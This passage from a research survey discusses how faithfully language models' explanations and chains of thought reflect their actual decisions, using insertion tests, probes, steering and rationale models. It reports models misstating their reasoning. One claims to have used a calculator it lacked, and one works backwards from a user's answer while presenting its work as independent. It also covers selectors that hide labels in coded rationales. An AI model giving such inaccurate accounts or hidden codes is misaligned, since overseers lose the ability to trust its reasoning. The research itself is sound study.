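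They measure the size of the shift by the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the labels' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ give the probability of each label $y$ before and after the insertion. In the horse example, "neutral" fell from 75.0% to 4.9%, "contradiction" rose from 23.6% to 94.4%, and "entailment" stayed at 0.1%. The TVD is half of $0.701 + 0.708$, or about 0.70.

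The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) is the correlation between this shift and mention, over all insertions:

$$\mathrm{CCT} = \operatorname{corr}(\mathrm{TVD}, M) = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{TVD}}_{M=1} - \overline{\mathrm{TVD}}_{M=0}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{TVD}}}\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

$M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't, $m$ is the share of insertions that the explanations mention, and $\sigma_{\mathrm{TVD}}$ is the standard deviation of the shifts. The numerator compares the average shift for mentioned words with the average for unmentioned ones, so the score is zero if the two averages are equal.

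The two tests can rank datasets quite differently. These are Llama-2 70B's results on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA (commonsense questions with five options each) when it answered first and then explained its answer.

| Dataset | Influential words that the explanations omit | CCT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks best on the counterfactual test and worst on the CCT. The human explanations in ECQA are long because they justify the right option and refute the wrong ones. Llama-2 imitated examples of them from its prompt, so its explanations repeated much of the question, including words that had not affected its prediction.

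Writing the explanation first didn't consistently help. It lowered the CCT on e-SNLI from 0.411 to 0.304 but raised it on ComVE from 0.172 to 0.238.

The CCT requires the model's label probabilities, which developers of closed models don't always provide. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, their 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues therefore introduced the Phi-CCT, which goes back to recording only whether the prediction changed:

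$$\text{Phi-CCT} = \operatorname{corr}(I, M) = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

$I$ is 1 if the prediction changes and 0 otherwise. The letters are the counts in the table of 100 insertions, with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row. For that table,

$$\text{Phi-CCT} = \frac{20 \times 50 - 20 \times 10}{\sqrt{40 \times 60 \times 30 \times 70}} = \frac{800}{2245} \approx 0.36$$

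So mentions carry some information about influence, but far from all of it. The score would be 1 only if the explanations mentioned all 40 influential words and none of the other 60.

If a model mentions all 100 words, $b$ and $d$ are zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The correlation is undefined because mention never varies. It is defined for a model that mentions 95% of the words regardless of influence. That model mentions 38 of the 40 influential words and 57 of the other 60, so the numerator is $38 \times 3 - 2 \times 57 = 0$. Its Phi-CCT score is therefore zero, even though it scores 95% on the counterfactual test.

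The Phi-CCT also leaves out differences that the CCT was designed to measure, such as the difference between a shift of 2 points and a shift of 48. This matters little in practice. Across all settings in the 2025 study, the Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original counterfactual test accounted for 6%. Cheah and colleagues later based a training reward on the Phi-CCT.

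One drawback is that the score depends on how often insertions change the prediction. Suppose a model still mentions half of the influential words and a sixth of the others, but only 40 of 1,000 insertions are influential. The model then mentions 20 influential words and omits 20, and it mentions 160 of the other words and omits 800. The Phi-CCT drops from 0.36 to 0.17, although the model mentions both kinds of words at the same rates as before. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of poor explanations on a dataset where insertions rarely change predictions.

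### Longer explanations mention more of everything

The 2025 study covered 62 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Half were pretrained models, trained only to continue text, and the other half were the same models after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow users' requests. None was a reasoning model like those Young tested with hints. Siegel and colleagues made 20,000 insertions in each of three datasets, e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE.

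The prompts for the pretrained models contained ten worked examples with human explanations, which the models imitated. The instruction-tuned models could also explain their answers without example explanations, and Siegel and colleagues varied the requested length from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". If instruction tuning gave models better access to what drives their answers, their explanations should have scored higher than the pretrained models' imitations.

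The instruction-tuned models scored higher on ECQA, but the pretrained models scored higher on e-SNLI. Length probably explains much of this. The human explanations used as examples are shorter than the instruction-tuned models' own on e-SNLI and ComVE, and longer on ECQA. Models that imitated short examples mentioned fewer words, both influential and harmless, and models that imitated long examples mentioned more of both.

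Suppose the model in the invented table is asked for comprehensive explanations and now mentions 32 of the 40 influential words and 30 of the 60 harmless ones. Missed influences fall from 20 to 8, and false mentions rise from 10 to 30. The score on the counterfactual test rises from 50% to 80%, while the Phi-CCT falls from 0.36 to 0.30. Both changes may result from longer explanations alone, with no change in the model's ability to identify what influences its decisions.

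To compare models that write at different lengths, Siegel and colleagues plot one point for each length instruction. The vertical axis is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, and the horizontal axis is the share of harmless words they mention. They add corner points for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything, join the outermost points and measure the area underneath. An area of 0.5 means that mentions carry no information about influence, and 1 means that they match it perfectly. A model can't raise the area just by writing more. The two invented settings together give 0.71.

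By this measure, larger models did better within each family. In the Qwen 2.5 family, they mentioned more of the influential words and fewer of the harmless ones. By contrast, instruction-tuned and pretrained models of the same size often lay close to the same curve, at different points along it.

Siegel and colleagues caution that larger models' explanations could be more faithful without the models being any better at reporting their own decisions. A more capable model is more likely to solve these tasks as a person would, and the reasons a person finds plausible are then also the true ones. The trend with size might not continue on tasks where people would reject the model's actual reasons.

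### Errors in recording influence and mention

All these scores depend on a program recognising a mention. Siegel and colleagues' program searches the explanation for the inserted word, either in its exact form or with its ending removed. If the inserted word is "joyous" and the explanation calls the horses "happy", the program records an omission.

Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 explanations by hand and found no paraphrases of the inserted words. But the explanations came from a small model that had learned to imitate short human explanations, and a modern chat model is more likely to paraphrase. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge whether an explanation mentions the inserted word, but early results suggested that this could introduce new errors.

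The program can also make the opposite mistake. Like Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline, it counts a word as mentioned even if the explanation falsely denies that the word mattered. It also accepts matches inside longer words, so it would find "red" in "tired".

Inserting words is an imperfect way to measure influence. A random adjective often makes the sentence strange, as in "a takeout person" in front of a brick wall. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues had a language model judge the insertions and kept the most natural 20%, but many of these were still odd, so in 2025 they kept only 5%. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) instead uses a GPT model to write 20 coherent insertions for each input. Even a sensible insertion may work indirectly, by drawing the tested model's attention to another part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues accept this but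 argue that the explanation should still mention the word, since inserting it changed the prediction.

The method also misses reasons that duplicate each other. If a review already calls a film dreadful, adding "tedious" may hardly change the probability of a negative label. The program then records no influence, although the model may rely on "tedious" as much as on "dreadful".

Finally, an insertion can change the right answer. Inserting "blue" made "contradiction" a reasonable answer, because a man in a black suit isn't a person in a blue suit. ComVE is especially prone to this because exactly one sentence in each pair is supposed to violate common sense, and after an insertion both or neither might.

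The test is still valid, since it doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct. The model changed its answer because of the word, and its explanation should reveal that. But some successes are less impressive, because when the new word does settle the question, a sensible justification will usually mention it, whether or not the model has any insight into its own decision. A harder case is a word like Spielberg's name, which influences the label without being a good reason for it. Some of the random adjectives and adverbs are like this, but the overall score doesn't separate them from words like "blue".

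### Consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure only consistency between outputs, an objection that would remain even if all these problems were fixed. The answer and the explanation could agree even if different processes inside the network produced them, so on this view consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model that passes could also still prove inconsistent on the next edit. Parcalabescu and Frank compare such tests to a police interrogation, and a test that examines the model's internals to a lie detector.

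They support this by running eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results varied widely. For Llama-2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test.

That spread is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests use different cues and different kinds of explanation. The 65% comes from inserting words and reading the explanation that follows the answer, while the 1% comes from adding a suggested answer and reading a chain of thought. A model's explanations could easily mention one cue and omit the other. Parcalabescu and Frank say they expected tests with such different designs to disagree. Still, the spread is a good reason not to treat any one of these numbers as the measure of a model's faithfulness.

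Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, gets somewhat closer to the model's computation. It hides different subsets of the input and averages the effects to estimate how much each input token raises or lowers the probability of the answer. It does the same for the probability of each token in the explanation, then compares the two patterns. The score is close to 1 if the same input tokens matter in the same proportions for both, and it can go as low as −1. Of the existing tests, the one that inserts words agreed with CC-SHAP most often. But Parcalabescu and Frank don't claim that CC-SHAP measures faithfulness either, and similar patterns wouldn't prove that the explanation states the right reason, since a model could use Spielberg's name both to choose the label and to write "the tone is warm".

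The correlation strengthens Siegel and colleagues' reply that a changed prediction reveals something about the model's decision process. Explanations can score reliably above zero only if they contain information about which words had an effect, and a model can't supply that just by repeating its input or always giving the same reason.

That answers the claim that the tests measure only consistency, but the information needn't come from the model's access to its own decision. Anyone who reads that the horses are joyous can guess that the word counts against "scrawny", without knowing anything about Llama-2. A model could make the same guess while writing its explanation, and it would often be right. To rule this out, Siegel and colleagues suggest tasks with several plausible routes to the answer, and edits that affect only some of them. The model then couldn't name the route it had taken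 just from a general sense of what makes a good reason.

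## Chains of thought written after the answer is settled

A chain of thought may have helped to produce the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. Researchers test whether it did by changing the reasoning to see if the answer changes, or by looking for the answer in the model's activations before the model has written any reasoning.

### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and deleting the reasoning

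*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One algebra question was what percentage of all "Huhulians" own at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option. In another run, the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. It calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was using its written reasoning.

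Lanham and colleagues made four kinds of edit:

| Edit to the reasoning | If the result changes | If the result stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut it off partway and ask for the answer | The answer depended on the missing steps. | The model could reach the answer without them. |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The answer depended on the text. | The model ignored the text, or corrected the mistake. |
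| Have another model reword it | The original wording carried information beyond its ordinary meaning. | The ordinary meaning was enough. |
| Replace it with dots, and compare accuracy with answering immediately | The model benefits from extra computation that the text doesn't describe. | Any benefit of reasoning comes from what the text says. |

Researchers measured how much a model's answers depended on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and recording how often the answer differed from the one the model gave with its full reasoning. Their score, roughly the average of these rates, was 0.44 for algebra questions but only 0.02 for easy school science questions, where the model was 96% accurate with or without reasoning. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning produced a similar ranking of tasks, with scores of 0.52 for algebra and 0.07 for easy science.

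A model can also depend on reasoning that doesn't make it more accurate. On a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the truncation score was 0.26, the second highest, although reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

Rewording the reasoning barely affected accuracy, and replacing it with dots was no better than answering immediately. So for this model, neither a code hidden in the wording nor extra computation explained the benefit of reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could answer more questions without reasoning.

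These results are now mainly of historical interest. The model typically wrote about four sentences of reasoning, while current reasoning models write much more and are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The tests are still useful, but an unchanged answer is hard to interpret, because a model that detects an inserted mistake and still gives the right answer will look as if its answer didn't depend on its reasoning.

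### A calculation, a guess and a calculation in reverse

Editing the reasoning can show that the answer depends on it, but not where the reasoning came from. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, investigates this by comparing three cases.

In one problem, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote 0.8, and the trace showed it working out the root, so the text matched the computation.

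Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't reliably calculate without a tool. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and gave a number. The trace showed no sign of a calculation, so the number was apparently a guess.

The researchers then gave the model the cosine problem with a note from the user, who claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The problem multiplies the cosine by 5, so the user would be right if the cosine were 0.8. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the researchers traced that value back to the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer, although its text looks like an independent calculation that confirms it.

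Inserting a mistake might not expose this. If someone changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well multiply by 5 and answer 3, no matter where the 0.8 came from.

The traces come from a method described in Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers train a "replacement model", which swaps parts of the original network for more interpretable components. These components represent the computation as features, many of which people can label, such as "something near 36". A graph then shows which features contributed to other features and to the next token.

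Because the replacement only approximates the original model, a path in the graph is a hypothesis about how the original works. Researchers can test it by suppressing the path's features in the original and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The method also replaces only some parts of the network. It takes as given the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.

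Finding a path from the user's 4 to the model's 0.8 is stronger evidence than finding no calculation of the cosine, since the replacement might have missed one. The three cases show that a model can calculate, guess or work backwards while writing similar-looking text, but not how often it does each.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to predict the yes-or-no answers of five chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. They then averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

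$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely the activations for a new question align with $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The standard score for such predictions is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with dots, or with a slightly edited version that pointed to the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

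| Question type | AUC before reasoning | Average accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | None | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
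| Does the statement fit the described order? | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Cox and colleagues note that the probes predict answers less well on tasks where reasoning helps more, such as the ordering problems. This pattern is loose, because reasoning helped almost as much with sport, where the probes did fairly well. The ordering problems also show why the dots test can mislead. The probes could only partly predict the answers, yet at least 80% of the answers stayed the same without the reasoning. A model may work out an answer only when it has to give one, so an answer that doesn't need the reasoning wasn't necessarily settled beforehand.

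### Changing the answer from inside

A probe could predict an answer from activations that have no effect on it. To test for an effect, Cox and colleagues steered the models, which means adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations as the model writes:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the steering. Steering along $w$ changed answers more often than equally strong steering in random directions. The comparison matters because strong enough steering in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which changes about half of all yes-or-no answers.

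The researchers then examined the chains of thought in which steering had changed the answer. One model, asked whether a sports sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, switched to "plausible" and wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Another wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In a sample of 200 of these chains of thought, a language model acting as judge found 47 that used false premises to support the new answer and 40 with true premises that didn't support it. Another 108 had false premises that didn't support the answer either, so steering often produced reasoning that failed to justify the model's answer.

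The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, and may have pushed it directly towards "yes" or "no". That would explain the limes example, where the reasoning stayed correct and only the conclusion changed. It doesn't explain the invented fact about Messi as easily. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering before the model answers, to separate its direct effect on the answer from its effect on the reasoning, but they didn't try this.

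They also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect compared with steering in random directions. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do more of their reasoning in the written text, though one model is little evidence for that.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got stronger results with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool. Probes predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs.

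At the highest steering strength, the decision changed in the following shares of 100 examples per direction:

| Model and benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling one | From not calling a tool to calling one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play the song. When steered towards calling a tool, it again noted that the tool only adjusted the volume, then reasoned that setting the volume to 100 was the right action. That text contains a bad argument for calling the tool, but no sign that the researchers had steered the model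 towards it.

On When2Call, steering changed 49% and 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning switched on, but only 18% and 29% with it off. If the reasoning merely justified a decision that steering had already fixed, switching the reasoning off should have made little difference. Some of the effect may have come through the reasoning, although the reasoning also gave the researchers more tokens to steer.

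### When the early answer is only a first guess

Suppose a model reads a harsh review of a Spielberg film, and the director's name initially makes "positive" the more likely label. The model then writes out its reasoning, which lists the reviewer's complaints, and switches to "negative". If the reasoning changes the label for one review in ten, a probe that reads the first guess perfectly will still predict 90% of the final labels. The probe's accuracy therefore wouldn't show that the reasoning had no effect.

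The anachronism questions support this interpretation. Probes predicted the answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers for every model. The early answer could therefore still change, even if the model's own reasoning usually led to the same answer. Similarly, Esakkiraja and colleagues found that the tool decision they read before the reasoning matched the one they read at the end just over 80% of the time, so the model may have revised its decision in just under 20% of cases.

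How early the answer becomes readable also depends on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on a corrected version of MMLU and on the harder GPQA Diamond. At successive points in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways: using a probe that combined activations from many tokens, making the model answer immediately, and asking another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

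On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate early on, well before the other model could find an answer in the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing as though it were undecided. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually, which suggests that the model was still working out the answer. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

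The later text on MMLU thus added little accuracy on average, though the model could still have been using it to check its answer and rarely finding a mistake. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially. This suggests that these passages reflect real uncertainty, but the evidence was mixed on whether the shifts happened at the same points in the text as the passages.

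A probe may also detect something other than a decision, such as a feature of the prompt that makes one answer likely. *Why2Speak* (2026) checks for this in a model that can act or abstain. A classifier that used only the text had an AUC of 0.631. Probes scored about the same, 0.64 to 0.68, through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. By then the model had written its reasons, so the probes might only have detected the content of those reasons.

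A probe may also pick up the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time. A separate probe identified the model's eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

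In an exploratory test, researchers replaced the activation just before the model named one candidate with an activation from just before it named another. This changed which candidate the model named next in 70% of cases. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement.

The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU. The probe predicted the final answer better than it predicted the next option to be mentioned, even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. The task, the model and the type of probe had all changed, so they couldn't tell which change caused the reversal. Their results don't rule out early decisions, but researchers who probe a model partway through its reasoning need to check that the probe isn't just predicting the next option.

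### Which internal states can reach the text

Even if something inside a model has settled the answer, the model may not be able to report it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which internal states a model can put into words. The title refers to a theory that information in the brain becomes consciously accessible when a shared "workspace" makes it available to many processes. They compare how brains and models function and take no position on whether models have experiences.

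Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Moving along that direction makes the model more likely to write the word, either immediately or later. To find these directions, the method calculates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

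Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts separates a general readiness to produce a word from effects specific to one context. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions, typically no more than 25, the J-space.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and was about to answer "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part at the same strength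 did so in 5% of trials, and this smaller effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

Information can affect the output without entering the J-space as a reportable concept. In one test, the model read a passage that called for an adjective next. When asked to predict the next word, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. That word appeared only when the model was asked about the part of speech.

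This suggests two reasons why an explanation might leave out Spielberg's name. The name could influence the label through states that the model can't report, so it gives a plausible reason instead, such as tone. Or the model could be able to report the influence but leave it out of the text. The lens does find concepts that the model keeps out of its output, including signs that it has recognised a test as fictional. But Gurnee and colleagues didn't test planted cues like Spielberg's name, and naming a concept is easier than explaining its effect on a decision.

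Models can also carry out short calculations in the J-space without writing them down. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying an unrelated sentence, it copied the sentence while "nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers. A chain of thought can therefore omit steps the model carried out internally.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces whole descriptions. The researchers trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description.

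When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, a description of its activations suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into activations and used it to steer the model. The steering worked about half the time. But the descriptions also contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers find that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

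## Models trained to predict and explain together, and rationales that encode the answer

Some researchers try to build the link between answer and explanation into the model, instead of looking for it in a trained model. They may train a single model to write both, or hide the input from the part of the system that predicts, so that it can use only the explanation. Papers on these designs usually call the explanation a rationale.

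### Noise and shared words

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) studied joint models, which write a label and a free-text rationale in a single output. They fine-tuned T5-Base (220 million parameters) on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with human-written reasons. One CoS-E question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion".

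A large enough model could learn to predict labels and to generate rationales as separate skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests that could expose this.

The noise test added random numbers to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens inside the model. If noise makes the rationale much worse but leaves the label intact, or the other way round, the two can't be closely linked. The test measured a rationale's quality by how much it helped another model answer correctly, compared with when that model was given the question alone.

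On the three-option version of CoS-E, label accuracy fell most steeply as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and the rationales were least helpful at 20. At a variance of 15, the model still answered "have fun" on one example question and gave a sensible reason. At 20, it repeated parts of the question and explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger". Results on the other two datasets were similar.

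This match is less informative than a mismatch would have been, because noise that makes the input unreadable will ruin any two processes that depend on it, even if they share nothing else. The rationales also weren't much help to begin with. On the five-option version, the joint model's rationales lowered the other model's accuracy by 6 points, while human rationales raised it by 19.

Like Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP, the feature-importance test checks whether the same input words matter for both the label and the rationale. The researchers calculated how strongly a tiny change to each token's embedding would affect the label and, separately, the rationale. They then removed the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens that mattered most for one output, retrained the model on the shortened inputs, and measured how much the other output got worse. On all three datasets, removing the tokens that mattered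 most for the label hurt the rationales more than removing random tokens did. On the three-option questions, label accuracy also fell further when they removed the tokens that mattered most for the rationale than when they removed random ones.

Some association of this kind is necessary for faithfulness. If the label depends on Spielberg's name and the rationale doesn't, the rationale can include the name's influence only by luck. As with CC-SHAP, though, association isn't sufficient, because the name could affect both outputs even if the rationale mentions only tone. Random removal is also an easy baseline to beat, because it will often remove words like "while" and "are", whereas "hamburger" and "friends" matter for almost anything a model could write about that question. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore describe their tests as a sanity check, and the models that passed are tiny by current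 standards.

In a pipeline, one model writes a rationale and another predicts from the rationale alone. This makes the answer depend on the rationale, but a rationale often leaves out information the question already gives, which is a reason to prefer joint models. Even with human rationales, a model that saw only the rationale and the options got 68.6% of the five-option questions right, compared with 80.8% for a model that also saw the question.

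### Select, then predict

Film reviews suit a pipeline better, because a few words of the review are often enough to reveal its verdict. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) set out a design in which the rationale consists of words from the input. A selector marks some of the words, and a predictor chooses the label from those words alone:

$$h = s(x), \qquad \hat y = p(h \odot x)$$

Here $x$ is the review, $s$ the selector and $p$ the predictor. The mask $h$ has a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for each hidden one, and $h \odot x$ is the review with the hidden words blanked out. Training adjusts the selector so that the predictor gets the label right from a short selection. It includes no examples of which words to select.

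Words outside the selection can't reach the predictor, so papers have called such rationales faithful by construction. One example is *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which trains the selector and the predictor separately.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that the selector still reads the whole review, so it can choose a label first and then signal that label through the words it selects. For example, the selector and the predictor might learn a code in which words from the start of a review mean "positive" and words from the end mean "negative". Given a scathing review of a Spielberg film, the selector detects the director's name, chooses "positive" and marks "The film opens". The predictor detects that the visible words are from the start of the review and outputs "positive".

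The label depends on the rationale but not on what its words mean, as in a chain of thought with a hidden code. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. The code could also be the number of words selected, or the selection of commas for one label and full stops for the other.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that if the input fully determines the label, a selector can encode the label by selecting at most one feature of each input. With two labels, for example, it could select the first word for "positive" and the second for "negative". The proof applies to selectors flexible enough to learn this. A penalty on long selections encourages such codes, because one coded word incurs a smaller penalty than several words that justify the label. Developers add the penalty because they expect short selections to be easy to interpret, as *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* had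 assumed.

A rationale can also mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative label than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases like "not disappointed". But the selector was trained to imitate human rationales, and people avoid giving a country as their reason. So the selector chooses "negative" because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor as the rationale.

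If the selector marks "disappointed" only when it has already classified the review as negative, the word becomes a reliable sign of a negative label within the system, even though it isn't one in ordinary reviews. The predictor can then learn to rely on it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a selector and a predictor together can create such a false association even when the original dataset contains none.

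### Catching the code

To see whether real systems might use codes, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict each system's decision from the mask alone, without seeing any words. On IMDB film reviews, where random guessing would be right half the time, the classifier reached 69.1% for the 2016 design and 54.2% for the one with separate training. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions. The mask could reveal the label without any code, for example if favourable reviewers tend to put their verdict in the last line.

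Holvoet's master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (2025), presents a stronger test. It uses FEVER, a dataset in which a model reads a claim and a document and decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim. This is impossible without knowing the claim. Holvoet trained a select-then-predict system with a penalty for selecting any word of the claim, so the predictor saw only words from the document.

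| What the predicting model saw | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The claim and the whole document | 92% |
| The whole document without the claim | 56% |
| A selected 10% of the input, with nothing from the claim | 80% |
| A selected 20% of the input, with nothing from the claim | 78% |

A fraction of the document was thus far more useful than the whole document. The document alone doesn't reveal whether an unseen claim is true, so the extra information must have come from which words the selector chose after reading the claim.

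Holvoet also gave the selected words to an outside predictor that had been trained on whole inputs, separately from the selector. It scored 49% on validation data, while the system's own predictor scored 82% on the same data. Holvoet uses this gap to measure unfaithfulness. The gap could exaggerate the problem, because a model trained only on whole texts may do badly on any fragments, but the comparison with the whole document doesn't have this weakness.

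The penalty pushed the system towards using a code. Without it, the outcome varied with the random starting values. Across 14 runs, the system selected from 2% to 94% of the claim, and some runs that selected only 2–4% still scored 75–77% on the test set. So a code can apparently develop without the penalty, but doesn't always.

As a remedy, Holvoet trained the system to keep its predictor's outputs close to those of the outside predictor on the same words. In the runs with the best validation accuracy, this cut the gap from 7 points to 1 when the selector could mark 20% of the input, but the gap grew from 3 points to 12 when the selector could mark only 10%.

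An outside predictor can expose a private code, but it would also classify "disappointed" as negative, so it wouldn't detect the hidden role of "Iran". *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easily conventional words pass this kind of check. It tests EVAL-X, a set of metrics meant to detect encoded labels by having a separate evaluator model predict the label from the selected words. The paper builds fake rationales by choosing the input words most typical of the predicted label, without examining how the model reached its prediction. On film reviews, the evaluator scored 83.7% with ten such words, too high for the metric to flag them.

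In Jacovi and Goldberg's predict-select-verify design, the predictor labels the whole review before the selector chooses any words. The selector then looks for words that are enough for the same predictor to give the same label, and the system presents them as supporting evidence. The selector can no longer determine the label, and leaving words out doesn't reduce accuracy. But if the predictor labelled the whole review "negative" because of "Iran", the word "disappointed" could still pass verification, and a reader could mistake this supporting evidence for the cause of the label.

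### Explanations that give away the label

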